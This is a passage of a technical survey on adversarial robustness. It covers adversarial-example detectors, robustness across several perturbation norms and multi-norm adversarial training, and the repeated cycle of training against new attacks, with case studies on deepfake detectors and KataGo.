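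The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$, though this again requires a slow search and loses some accuracy on clean images. Allowing a model to reject inputs therefore about doubles the distance at which it can be robust. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is proved, fit this well. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

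### Attackers who do not know about the detector

A defender can reasonably reply that many attackers are less well informed. Someone who copies a published attack without knowing about the detector will mostly fail if the detector catches 98.5% of that attack's examples. Some designers now claim no more than this. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), for instance, limits its claim for a language-model detector to inputs from people who have not adapted to it.

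For the detector to work, the attacker must be unaware of it and must also use an attack like those in its training data. Carlini and Wagner found six of the ten detectors much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them, because the attack was stronger.

False alarms also limit detectors, because clean inputs usually far outnumber adversarial ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 98% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 98 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. With the same detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 9% would be real. Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting future detectors' detection rates at 1% false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses both the 5% and 1% rates, and treats 1% as closer to real use because people have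 to deal with the alarms.

False alarms can also rise when a detector moves from test data to real data. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a particle-physics detector trained on simulated collisions, a setting with no adaptive attacker. At high thresholds, the detector accepted only about 80% of real recorded collisions, so it flagged roughly a fifth of ordinary events.

### Training the detector against an informed attacker

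Recent detectors recognise unfamiliar attacks better than those of 2017 did. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that uses a vision-language model to measure how well an image matches each of many general descriptions, then looks at the pattern of matches. The paper reports AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher detector score than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on PGD had an AUC of 98.9% against PGD and between 90% and 98% against four other fixed attacks. When the PGD attack also targeted the detector, the AUC was 82.4%. The two experiments differed in other details too, but success against several fixed attacks was a poor guide to success against an attack designed with knowledge of the detector.

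A detector with an AUC of about 80% still misses many attacks. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adds a second network that checks the classifier's answer and rejects the image if it gives that answer too low a probability. During training, the attack tries to fool both networks, and the second network learns to recover the correct label. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 79% against an informed PGD attack. When it was set to reject 5.6% of clean images, it missed 57% of the successful adversarial examples.

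That is a real improvement, because between 98% and 100% got past four older kinds of detector when the attack was designed to take them into account. The improvement came from training against the informed attack. In one comparison, leaving out that training raised the share that got through from 54% to 99.8%. The detector also did about equally well against two other informed attacks that were not used in training and had the same $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

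An informed attack with an $L_2$ limit of 3.0 got 96% of its examples past the detector. This limit allowed every change that the old limit of 8/255 did, and more, because no change within 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an $L_2$ size above 1.74. On STL-10, which contains larger photographs, only 38% got through, perhaps because the same $L_2$ limit allows less change per pixel in a larger image.

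## Changing the kind of perturbation

Most of the failures before that last attack on the detector happened because the attacker searched a single perturbation set more effectively. But a classifier can withstand every search of one set and still fail when the attacker alters a few pixels heavily or rotates the picture slightly. Training may have worked as intended but not covered these perturbations.

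### Three regions around one photograph

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. An $L_\infty$ limit keeps the perturbed image inside a box around that point, an $L_2$ limit keeps it inside a ball, and an $L_1$ limit keeps it inside a diamond-like shape with its corners on the axes through that point. Researchers often use limits of 8/255 for $L_\infty$, 0.5 for $L_2$ and 12 for $L_1$. The table shows what each limit allows, in brightness steps of 1/255.

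| Limit | Largest change to one value | Equal change to every value | Greatest $L_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps | 1.74 |
| $L_2$, 0.5 | 127.5 steps | 2.3 steps | 0.5 |
| $L_1$, 12 | 255 steps | 1 step | 3.46 |

None of the three regions contains another. The box's corners are $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$ from its center, well outside the ball. But the ball allows a single value to change by 16 times the box's limit, and the diamond allows twelve values to go from black to white.

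Perfect robustness within the box therefore guarantees very little robustness within the ball. The largest ball that fits inside the box has a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, which is about a sixteenth of the usual $L_2$ limit of 0.5. Croce and Hein (2021) calculated in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that robustness in both the box and the diamond raises the guaranteed $L_2$ radius to about 0.22, still less than half the usual limit.

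For a linear classifier the guarantee is much better, about 0.6. Its decision boundary is flat, so if the boundary misses every corner of the box and the diamond, it also misses everything between those corners. A neural network's boundary bends, so the calculation is only a rule of thumb, but it seems to be a good one. Croce and Hein trained networks with several pairs of $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ limits, all chosen to give the same predicted $L_2$ radius, and the networks' measured $L_2$ robustness was similar.

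### Networks hardened against one kind of change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under $L_\infty$ attack, but only 16.4% under $L_1$ changes of up to about 7.8. They also tested it against a 2017 spatial attack by Engstrom and colleagues, which rotates the image by up to 30 degrees, shifts it by up to three pixels, and searches for a combination that fools the network. Accuracy under this attack was 9.0%, calculated from the averages Tramèr and Boneh report. An undefended network scored 5.9%, so the $L_\infty$ training gave almost no protection against this attack.

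In the reverse experiment, a network trained on rotated and shifted images scored about 83% against rotations and shifts but 0.0% against $L_\infty$ changes. Some protection does carry over between norms, however. A network trained on $L_1$ examples still had 53.4% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack.

On handwritten digits, $L_\infty$ training also kept gradient-based tests from revealing the weakness. Tramèr and Boneh's digit network, trained with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, had 91.1% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack. Under PGD, a gradient-based attack, with an $L_2$ limit of 2, its accuracy was 78.1%, higher than that of a network trained on $L_2$ examples (74.7%). But an $L_2$ attack that uses only the predicted class reduced the $L_\infty$-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%.

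They found the cause in the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most of a digit image is black background, with values of exactly 0, and no allowed $L_\infty$ change can raise such a pixel past the threshold. An $L_2$ or $L_1$ attack can raise a few pixels well past it, but the gradient at a black pixel is close to zero and gives little information about which pixels to raise. PGD training had therefore made the network genuinely robust to $L_\infty$ changes, but had masked the gradients needed to find $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks.

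The network did what it was trained to do, so it would be unfair to call this overfitting, as some researchers have. The mistake is to treat an $L_\infty$ score as a measure of robustness to small changes in general.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) made a broader comparison on full-size photographs from a hundred ImageNet classes. It used five types of attack, each at six or seven strengths, for a total of 32 attacks. Three types were the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks. The fourth limited the change to the frequency components that JPEG compression uses, and the fifth was an elastic deformation, which shifts pixels smoothly.

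For each type of perturbation, the researchers trained networks at a range of strengths and then ran all 32 attacks against them. Training on strong elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against every other type. Training on $L_2$ examples worked better than the more popular $L_\infty$ training, with slightly lower accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy under all the others.

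Kang and colleagues used attack strengths ranging from nearly harmless to severe because a single strength can mislead. Protection can seem to carry over when the second attack is so weak that almost any network resists it, or seem not to when the attack is so strong that every network fails. They drew only conclusions that did not depend on how one matches the strength of an elastic deformation to that of pixel noise.

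### How large the fall is

*Auto-ART*, the 2026 literature review, also includes an experiment on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers. It reports a mean fall of 23.5 points from accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack to worst-case accuracy across several kinds of change. This figure is not very reliable. The paper's abstract describes it as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, but the main text gives 11.2 points for that gap. The worst case is the lowest score under any one norm, which can miss images that fail only under another norm. The experiment also used several limits for each norm, and the reported fall is not tied to any one of them.

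Croce and Hein measured a much larger fall, and their measurements are clearer. They tested five strong $L_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 networks with the three limits in the table above and reported union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in every set. Accuracy was between 50.9% and 65.6% under $L_\infty$ attack, but union accuracy was between 5.0% and 10.8%, a fall of 46 to 58 points. For one of the five, which also appears to be among *Auto-ART*'s ten, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 8.1%.

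On ImageNet, two networks with 29.8% and 36.7% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack had a union accuracy of 0.0%. $L_1$ perturbations accounted for the whole loss in all seven networks.

### A problem on which no classifier resists both

Tramèr and Boneh found a simple problem on which no classifier can resist both kinds of change, so a lack of training on the other kinds may not fully explain these results.

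They first defined two error rates for a classifier $C$ facing perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\left[\,C(x+\delta) \neq y \text{ for some } \delta \in S_i\,\right],$$

$$R_{\max} = \Pr\left[\,C(x+\delta) \neq y \text{ for some } \delta \in S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n\,\right].$$

With two sets, an image vulnerable to only one counts as half an error in $R_{\text{avg}}$ and a whole error in $R_{\max}$, so the worst-case rate is never lower than the average. Union accuracy is $1 - R_{\max}$.

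In their problem, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. Another $d$ features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the sum of all $d$ can be very informative.

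Take $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $p_0 = 95\%$. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. The attacker is under either an $L_\infty$ limit, which allows changing every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$, or an $L_1$ limit, which allows changes whose sizes add up to at most 2.

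| Classifier | No attack | $L_\infty$ attack | $L_1$ attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50.0% |

The $L_\infty$ attacker barely moves the strong feature but shifts the weak sum by 600, enough to reverse it. The $L_1$ attacker can use its whole budget to move the strong feature from 1 to −1, whereas the same budget moves the weak sum by only 2.

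Tramèr and Boneh prove that with these limits, every classifier has $R_{\text{avg}} \geq 1/2$, even one that combines the two kinds of feature, so none does better than always giving the same answer. The proof uses only two specific attacks.

1. The $L_\infty$ attack subtracts $2y\eta$ from every weak feature. Their mean changes from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The strong feature stays as it was.
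2. The $L_1$ attack replaces $x_0$ with $-x_0$. The strong feature now looks like that of the other class, and the weak features stay as they were.
3. Apply the first attack to an example of class +1 and the second to an example of class −1. In both cases the strong feature comes from class +1 and the weak features from class −1. The two results have the same distribution, yet their correct labels are opposite.

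Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such an input, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature comes from class −1 and the weak ones from class +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\tfrac12\,(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}).$$

They add up to exactly 1, so the classifier loses as much against one attack as it gains against the other. An attacker who can choose any allowed change does at least as well as these two attacks.

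A similar result holds for $L_\infty$ changes combined with rotations and shifts. Here the features form a grid, the strong feature varies a little around the label $y$, and a rotation or shift can move it to one of $N$ positions. A shift of up to three pixels each way gives 49 positions. A classifier can ignore every position the strong feature could occupy, but then it depends on the weak features, which an $L_\infty$ change can reverse. The average error across the two attacks is at least $1/2$ minus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

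Neither theorem shows that the same holds for photographs. The first proof assumes that the features are independent once the label is fixed, that an attack within the limits can fully disguise each group, and that the classifier has no other information. If there were one more feature, equal to $5y$, a classifier could use it to be right every time, because neither an $L_\infty$ change of 0.06 nor an $L_1$ change of 2 can reverse its sign. Photographs probably contain many such features, since people recognise objects under both kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh suggest only that networks pick up superficial statistics that behave like the features in their problem.

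### Training on several sets at once

The obvious remedy is to train on all the kinds of change one is worried about. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. Both run a separate attack for each perturbation set on every training image. The "max" version trains on whichever altered image has the highest loss, and the "avg" version trains on all of them:

$$L_{\text{MAX}} = \max_{i}\,\max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad L_{\text{AVG}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

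On CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes, MAX reached a union accuracy of 61.1% and AVG 59.4%. The networks trained on a single kind of change had scored 71.0% and 66.2% on their own attacks, so a network that matched both could have reached 66.2%. MAX fell about 5 points short. It also fell about 5 points short on $L_\infty$ changes and rotations, reaching 65.7% out of a possible 71.0%. The networks trained on both kinds of change classified all of their attacked training images correctly. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that these networks memorised the images because they could not learn enough features that resist both kinds of change.

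MAX did worse on digits, reaching only 52.4% accuracy against $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ changes together, because the network again learned thresholds that kept the gradient attacks used in training from finding its weakness.

The quality of the training attack matters as much here as it did with FGSM. PGD's natural $L_1$ step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, which makes the search very slow. Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack that changes a chosen share of the values at each step. When they kept that share fixed during training, the network overfitted to it and was not robust in general, so they drew the share at random each time.

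Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, pointed out another weakness of MAX and AVG, which is that each attack searches its own set and ignores the others. Their method, multi steepest descent or MSD, runs one search across all the sets. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
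2. Make three candidate steps from it: the signs of the gradient for $L_\infty$, the gradient scaled to a fixed length for $L_2$, and a change to the few values with the largest gradients for $L_1$.
3. Project each candidate back into its own perturbation set.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and continue from there.

The search for an adversarial perturbation can therefore start in the ℓ∞ ball and end in the ℓ1 ball. Maini and colleagues reported union accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under every perturbation type tested. On CIFAR-10 it was 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. On handwritten digits it was 58.4% for MSD, 34.9% for AVG and 42.1% for MAX.

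Croce and Hein later compared the methods again, using a stronger standard set of attacks. Their table also includes SAT, which picks one of the three norms at random for each batch, and their own method, E-AT, which trains on $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ examples only. E-AT leaves out $L_2$ because, by the geometry above, robustness to $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ should also cover an $L_2$ radius of about 0.6. The times come from a separate run in which they adapted an existing network of the same design.

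| Training | Clean | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_1$ | Union | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 s |
| $L_2$ only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | – |
| $L_1$ only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | – |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 s |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 s |
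| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 s |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 s |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 s |

Training on several norms raises union accuracy from 6.3% to about 44%, but lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 points under $L_\infty$ attack and by about 3 to 4 points on clean images. MAX takes three times as long as ordinary adversarial training and MSD twice as long, while E-AT takes hardly any longer and comes within 2 points of both.

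MSD's large advantage over MAX disappears in this comparison. That advantage may have come from a weak $L_1$ attack in the earlier experiments. The network that Maini and colleagues trained only on $L_1$ examples had 7.9% accuracy under $L_1$ attack, whereas Croce and Hein's had 59.5%. MAX depends on each separate attack being strong, so a weak $L_1$ attack would hurt it badly. MSD still seemed easier to tune. On digits, it exceeded 50% accuracy in around 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while MAX exceeded 40% accuracy in only a tenth of them.

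Croce and Hein also found that a network trained against one norm can quickly become robust to the others. After three epochs of E-AT, the CIFAR-10 network that had fallen from 65.6% to 8.1% reached a union accuracy of 51.2%, though its $L_\infty$ accuracy dropped by 11.3 points. One epoch raised the two ImageNet networks from 0.0% to about 22%.

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to reduce that loss. They used the two attacks that cover the most volume, usually $L_\infty$ and $L_1$, and added a penalty to the MAX training loss. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the first attack, the penalty pulls its probabilities under the second attack towards those under the first. Union accuracy reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 with a large network and 29.1% on ImageNet. With the smaller network in the table above, it was 44.6%, barely better than MAX, which suggests that the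 larger network and its extra training data account for much of the 53.3%.

Even a defence designed for several norms is designed for particular limits. The same paper reports that when the $L_2$ limit was raised from 0.5 to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX and 37.1% for RAMP. Training on the two extremes should cover a radius of only 0.6, so E-AT had left a large part of the ball unprotected.

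Progress since then has been gradual. *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of limits. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and combines them differently for each image. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

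### Attacks that combine two kinds of change

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one kind of change for each image. An attacker can also combine two kinds, for example by rotating a picture slightly and then adding a little noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested such combinations with attacks that use a fraction $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other, so that the total stays comparable.

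Against a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by mixing two norms. Suppose the full $L_\infty$ budget can lower the correct class's score by $A$ and the full $L_1$ budget can lower it by $B$. The drop is proportional to the budget used, so an attacker who uses a fraction $\beta$ of the $L_\infty$ budget and $1-\beta$ of the $L_1$ budget lowers the score by $\beta A + (1-\beta)B$, which is never more than the larger of $A$ and $B$.

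A rotation behaves differently. In the toy problem, it hides the strong feature at one of $N$ positions, and an attacker with half as many positions to choose from can still hide it nearly as well. The attacker can then use half of the $L_\infty$ budget on the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for certain linear classifiers on this problem, this mixed attack is strictly stronger than one that can choose either a rotation or an $L_\infty$ perturbation but can't combine them.

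They found the same difference in real networks, all trained with MAX on the two kinds of change concerned.

| Images | Kinds of change | Accuracy, one kind per image | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Digits | $L_\infty$ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

A digit network that had trained on both noise and rotation thus lost another 21 points when the two came together at reduced strength.

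*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) extends the idea to sequences of changes, and its attack also searches for the most damaging order. Training on such sequences made networks considerably more robust to them. But in *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) consider the colour and rotation changes in this line of work fairly weak, because each applies a single hue shift or angle to the whole picture. Stronger attacks adjust the colour or position of each pixel separately.

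### Colour and shape

Dai and colleagues tested 16 hardened CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of change at 20 strengths each, including per-pixel colour shifts and two kinds of spatial distortion. For each attack, they divided a network's accuracy by that of a small network trained on that attack. By this measure, the best network averaged 67.8% over all 180 attacks. No network scored above 3.3% on its worst attack, and in the worst case every network did worse than random guessing. Accuracy can fall below chance because an attacker steers the network towards wrong answers.

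The worst case is a severe standard here because none of the networks had trained on all of these attacks, and some attacks were stronger than any used in training. The ranking of the attacks is more informative. Spatial distortions were the hardest to resist. When Dai and colleagues trained networks for longer using a measure of visual similarity, average robustness rose, but robustness to elastic deformations, a type of spatial distortion, got worse.

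The conflict also seems to be mostly one-way. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and measures how training on one kind affects resistance to others, starting from a CIFAR-10 network already hardened against $L_\infty$ attacks. Training on norm-limited changes helped against most "semantic" attacks, which alter things like colour or shape, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited changes. In total, the harm outweighed the benefit. Networks that Kang and colleagues trained on elastic deformations had shown the same pattern six years earlier.

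*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) offers an explanation for colour changes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and suppose the network can tell the classes apart only if $g$ has a component of at least $C$ along some unit vector $u$. The shortest such gradient has length $C$ and points along $u$. But to resist small colour changes, $g$ must have no component along any direction that changes the image's colour.

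Suppose $u$ has a component of length 0.8 within the colour directions and one of length 0.6 at right angles to them. Only the second can now contribute, so the gradient must have length $C/0.6$, or about $1.67\,C$. The damage from a small $L_2$ change is roughly proportional to that length, so protecting the network against colour changes makes it about two-thirds more sensitive to noise. This argument holds only for small changes and assumes that the required $C$ stays the same after the network stops using colour.

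Their measurements on CIFAR-100 fit this account. RAMP scored 25.5% under $L_\infty$ attack but 2.9% under an attack that alters colour. MNG, a method that learns what noise to add during training, scored 4.7% under $L_\infty$ attack and 30.3% under the colour attack.

Norm-limited noise shows up mainly in an image's fine detail, while colour changes show up mainly in its broad, smooth variations. The paper's own method, TaFD, first classifies which kind of attack an image has probably undergone, then sends it through a part of the network trained for that kind. Its accuracy was 13.6% under the $L_\infty$ attack and 37.4% under the colour attack. These results are better balanced, but the $L_\infty$ accuracy is only about half of RAMP's.

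Sorting images by attack also gives the attacker another component to fool. Xie and colleagues therefore used BPDA to pass gradients through the sorting step when they tested the defence. But Tramèr and Boneh had warned that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither. An image with both noise and a colour shift is particularly difficult because neither specialised part has trained on the combination.

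## Adding each new attack to the training set

When a new attack gets past a hardened classifier, the natural response is to train on that attack too. Methods such as MAX do this for a list of perturbations known in advance, but the list grows as people publish or use attacks the defender had not thought of. Although each round of retraining can fix a real weakness, good results on past attacks are weak evidence that the classifier will withstand the next one.

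### Why known attacks understate the danger

Call the first $k$ attacks $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and treat each as a fixed rule that turns an image $x$ with label $y$ into one allowed altered image. For a classifier with parameters $\theta$, the average worst loss over these attacks, and over everything in the perturbation set $S$, are

$$R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le k} L(\theta, a_i(x,y), y)\right], \qquad R_S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

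Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters that minimise $R_k$, and $\theta^*$ those that minimise $R_S$. Then

$$R_k(\theta_k) \;\le\; R_k(\theta^*) \;\le\; R_S(\theta^*) \;\le\; R_S(\theta_k).$$

The first inequality holds because $\theta_k$ is the best choice against the known attacks, the second because the known attacks make only allowed changes, and the third because $\theta^*$ is the best choice against all allowed changes. The defender measures the quantity on the far left, but an attacker with unlimited time to search achieves the one on the far right. For example, the defender might measure a loss of 0.1 when the worst-case loss is 3.0 for the classifier in use and 0.8 for the best possible classifier.

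Adding an attack to the list can only raise $R_k(\theta_k)$ or leave it unchanged. A training loss that rises from round to round therefore doesn't mean that the classifier is getting worse, because each round's loss includes an attack that earlier rounds left out.

### When the cycle ends

Under ideal conditions the cycle does end. Suppose it runs like this:

1. The defender finds the parameters $\theta_k$ that minimise the worst loss over every attack on the list.
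2. The attacker finds the worst allowed change to each image for those parameters.
3. If these changes raise the average worst loss above $R_k(\theta_k)$, they join the list as a new attack, and the defender goes back to step 1. Otherwise the cycle stops.

If the number of possible attacks is finite, the cycle has to stop, because an attack already on the list cannot raise the loss above the worst on the list and so is never added twice. When the cycle stops, the two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so no other parameters have a lower worst-case loss.

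Even if the cycle is finite, it could take too long to finish, because a single CIFAR-10 image has an astronomical number of allowed versions. The final classifier may also be bad. In Tramèr and Boneh's problem with strong and weak features, it would do no better than guessing.

Real defenders and attackers also find only approximate optima, so a cycle can seem to have ended only because the attacker's search was weak. Attackers can also invent kinds of change outside $S$, adding new entries to a list that was supposed to be complete. A defender who drops old attacks may repeat the cycle forever. In the two-by-two example from the background section, a defender who trains only on the latest attack keeps switching between the two defences, scoring 90% against the last attack and 20% against the next.

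### Deepfake detectors and three attacks

A deepfake detector is a classifier that predicts whether a picture of a face is real or AI-generated. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors (Xception, UCF, RECCE, SPSL and SRM) on the FaceForensics++ collection. Some use visible flaws, and others use traces in an image's frequency components. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with four steps, and FPBA, which targets deepfake detectors and alters both pixels and frequencies. All three had an $L_\infty$ limit of 9/255.

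For each defence, the researchers trained the detectors from scratch on 80% clean and 20% attacked images, splitting the attacked images equally between attacks when they used more than one. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five detectors. When the researchers trained on two attacks, they reported the success rate only for the attack left out of training.

| Attacks used in training | FGSM succeeds | PGD succeeds | FPBA succeeds |
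|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| FGSM | 0.4% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| PGD | 31.1% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| FPBA | 32.1% | 52.3% | 1.4% |
| FGSM and PGD | – | – | 35.7% |
| FGSM and FPBA | – | 29.7% | – |
| PGD and FPBA | 29.7% | – | – |
| All three | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Averaged across detectors, each attack almost never succeeded once it was in the training set, but every attack left out still succeeded about 30% of the time or more. The results for left-out attacks varied by detector. After FGSM training, FGSM succeeded at most 1.4% of the time against any detector, while PGD's success rate ranged from 7.9% against SRM to 72.0% against RECCE.

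Some protection carries over between attacks. PGD's success rate fell from 99.6% to about half after training on either of the other attacks, and to 29.7% after training on both. But training on more attacks didn't always help. FPBA succeeded 29.5% of the time after training on PGD alone and 35.7% after training on PGD and FGSM, possibly because adding FGSM images halved PGD's share of the training set.

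Serrano and colleagues made the training attack images in advance, and made the test images using detectors with no hardening. Because the training images were fixed, the detectors could not learn to weaken the attack during training, the way networks trained on FGSM can. They probably learned to recognise the traces of each attack instead, as the adversarial-example detectors of 2017 had. No attack in the study used a hardened detector's gradients, so the 0.1% to 1.8% in the last row applies only to images made against unhardened detectors. The figures could be far higher for images made against the hardened ones.

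The gains mostly disappeared on faces from a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2. With attack images made on an unhardened detector of the same design, the average success rate was 53.0% before hardening. It rose to 66.1% after FGSM training, 58.4% after PGD training and 59.1% after training on all three attacks. Only FPBA training lowered it, to 47.5%. Against detectors trained on two of the attacks, the third succeeded more often than it had against unhardened detectors. FPBA's success rate rose from 45.5% to 64.1%, FGSM's from 48.4% to 55.5% and PGD's from 65.1% to 68.1%. These rates seem to include images that the detectors would have misclassified without an attack, which are common in an unfamiliar collection. But hardening slightly improved the detectors' performance on clean Celeb-DF-V2 images, so ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain the rise.

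### Nine rounds of Go

The deepfake study covers one round of a cycle, while *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) follows nine rounds in the board game Go. The target was KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. KataGo judges positions with a neural network rather than classifying images, but an attacker can still look for positions that the network misjudges. KataGo also explores possible continuations before each move. The amount of exploration is measured in "visits", and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

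Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo with a strategy that amateurs easily beat. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would see the danger and capture the small group first.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a fraction of a per cent of the program's training games from hand-made positions of this type. After a year, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new ones. The first used another version of the ring. The second used a quite different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. After the developer added positions from both to the training games, the two adversaries' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from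 91% to 0%. Another adversary, again using a ring, beat the updated program.

The second defence trained KataGo and its adversary in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against that adversary levelled off. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
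|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| A year of hand-made positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| A year of hand-made positions | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Both of those attacks added | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Fresh ring attack | 512 | 81% |
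| Nine rounds of retraining | The same fresh attack | 4,096 | 4% |

KataGo kept losing because it learned to handle the variations of the attack it had already met without learning the general rule for beating them. Forgetting does not explain the defeats, since the training data still contained the games from every earlier round, and with a moderate amount of search each version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries before it. New attacks kept appearing, and most were variations on one idea. The ninth adversary favoured a very small group inside the ring, and others made the inner group larger or put it elsewhere. People barely notice such differences, and someone who can beat one variation can almost certainly beat them all.

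To test whether the network's design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. A ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The nine rounds did help. Two new attackers did well at 512 visits but won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096, and their training had stalled. Tseng and colleagues caution that such training can stall for a long time and then suddenly succeed, and the ninth adversary shows that winning attacks still existed at 65,536 visits. The hardening also appears to have weakened ordinary play, since the undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the final version. Still, stopping any one fixed attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

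### Forgetting the old attacks

KataGo could keep all its old games, but a defender in a hurry may train only on the newest attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured the result in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They hardened a CIFAR-10 network against $L_2$ changes, then added three more attacks one at a time, in this order: StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly; $L_\infty$ changes; and ReColor, which alters colours. After adding each one, they trained the network for ten more passes through the data on only the new attack.

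| Latest attack in training | $L_2$ | StAdv | $L_\infty$ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| $L_\infty$ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

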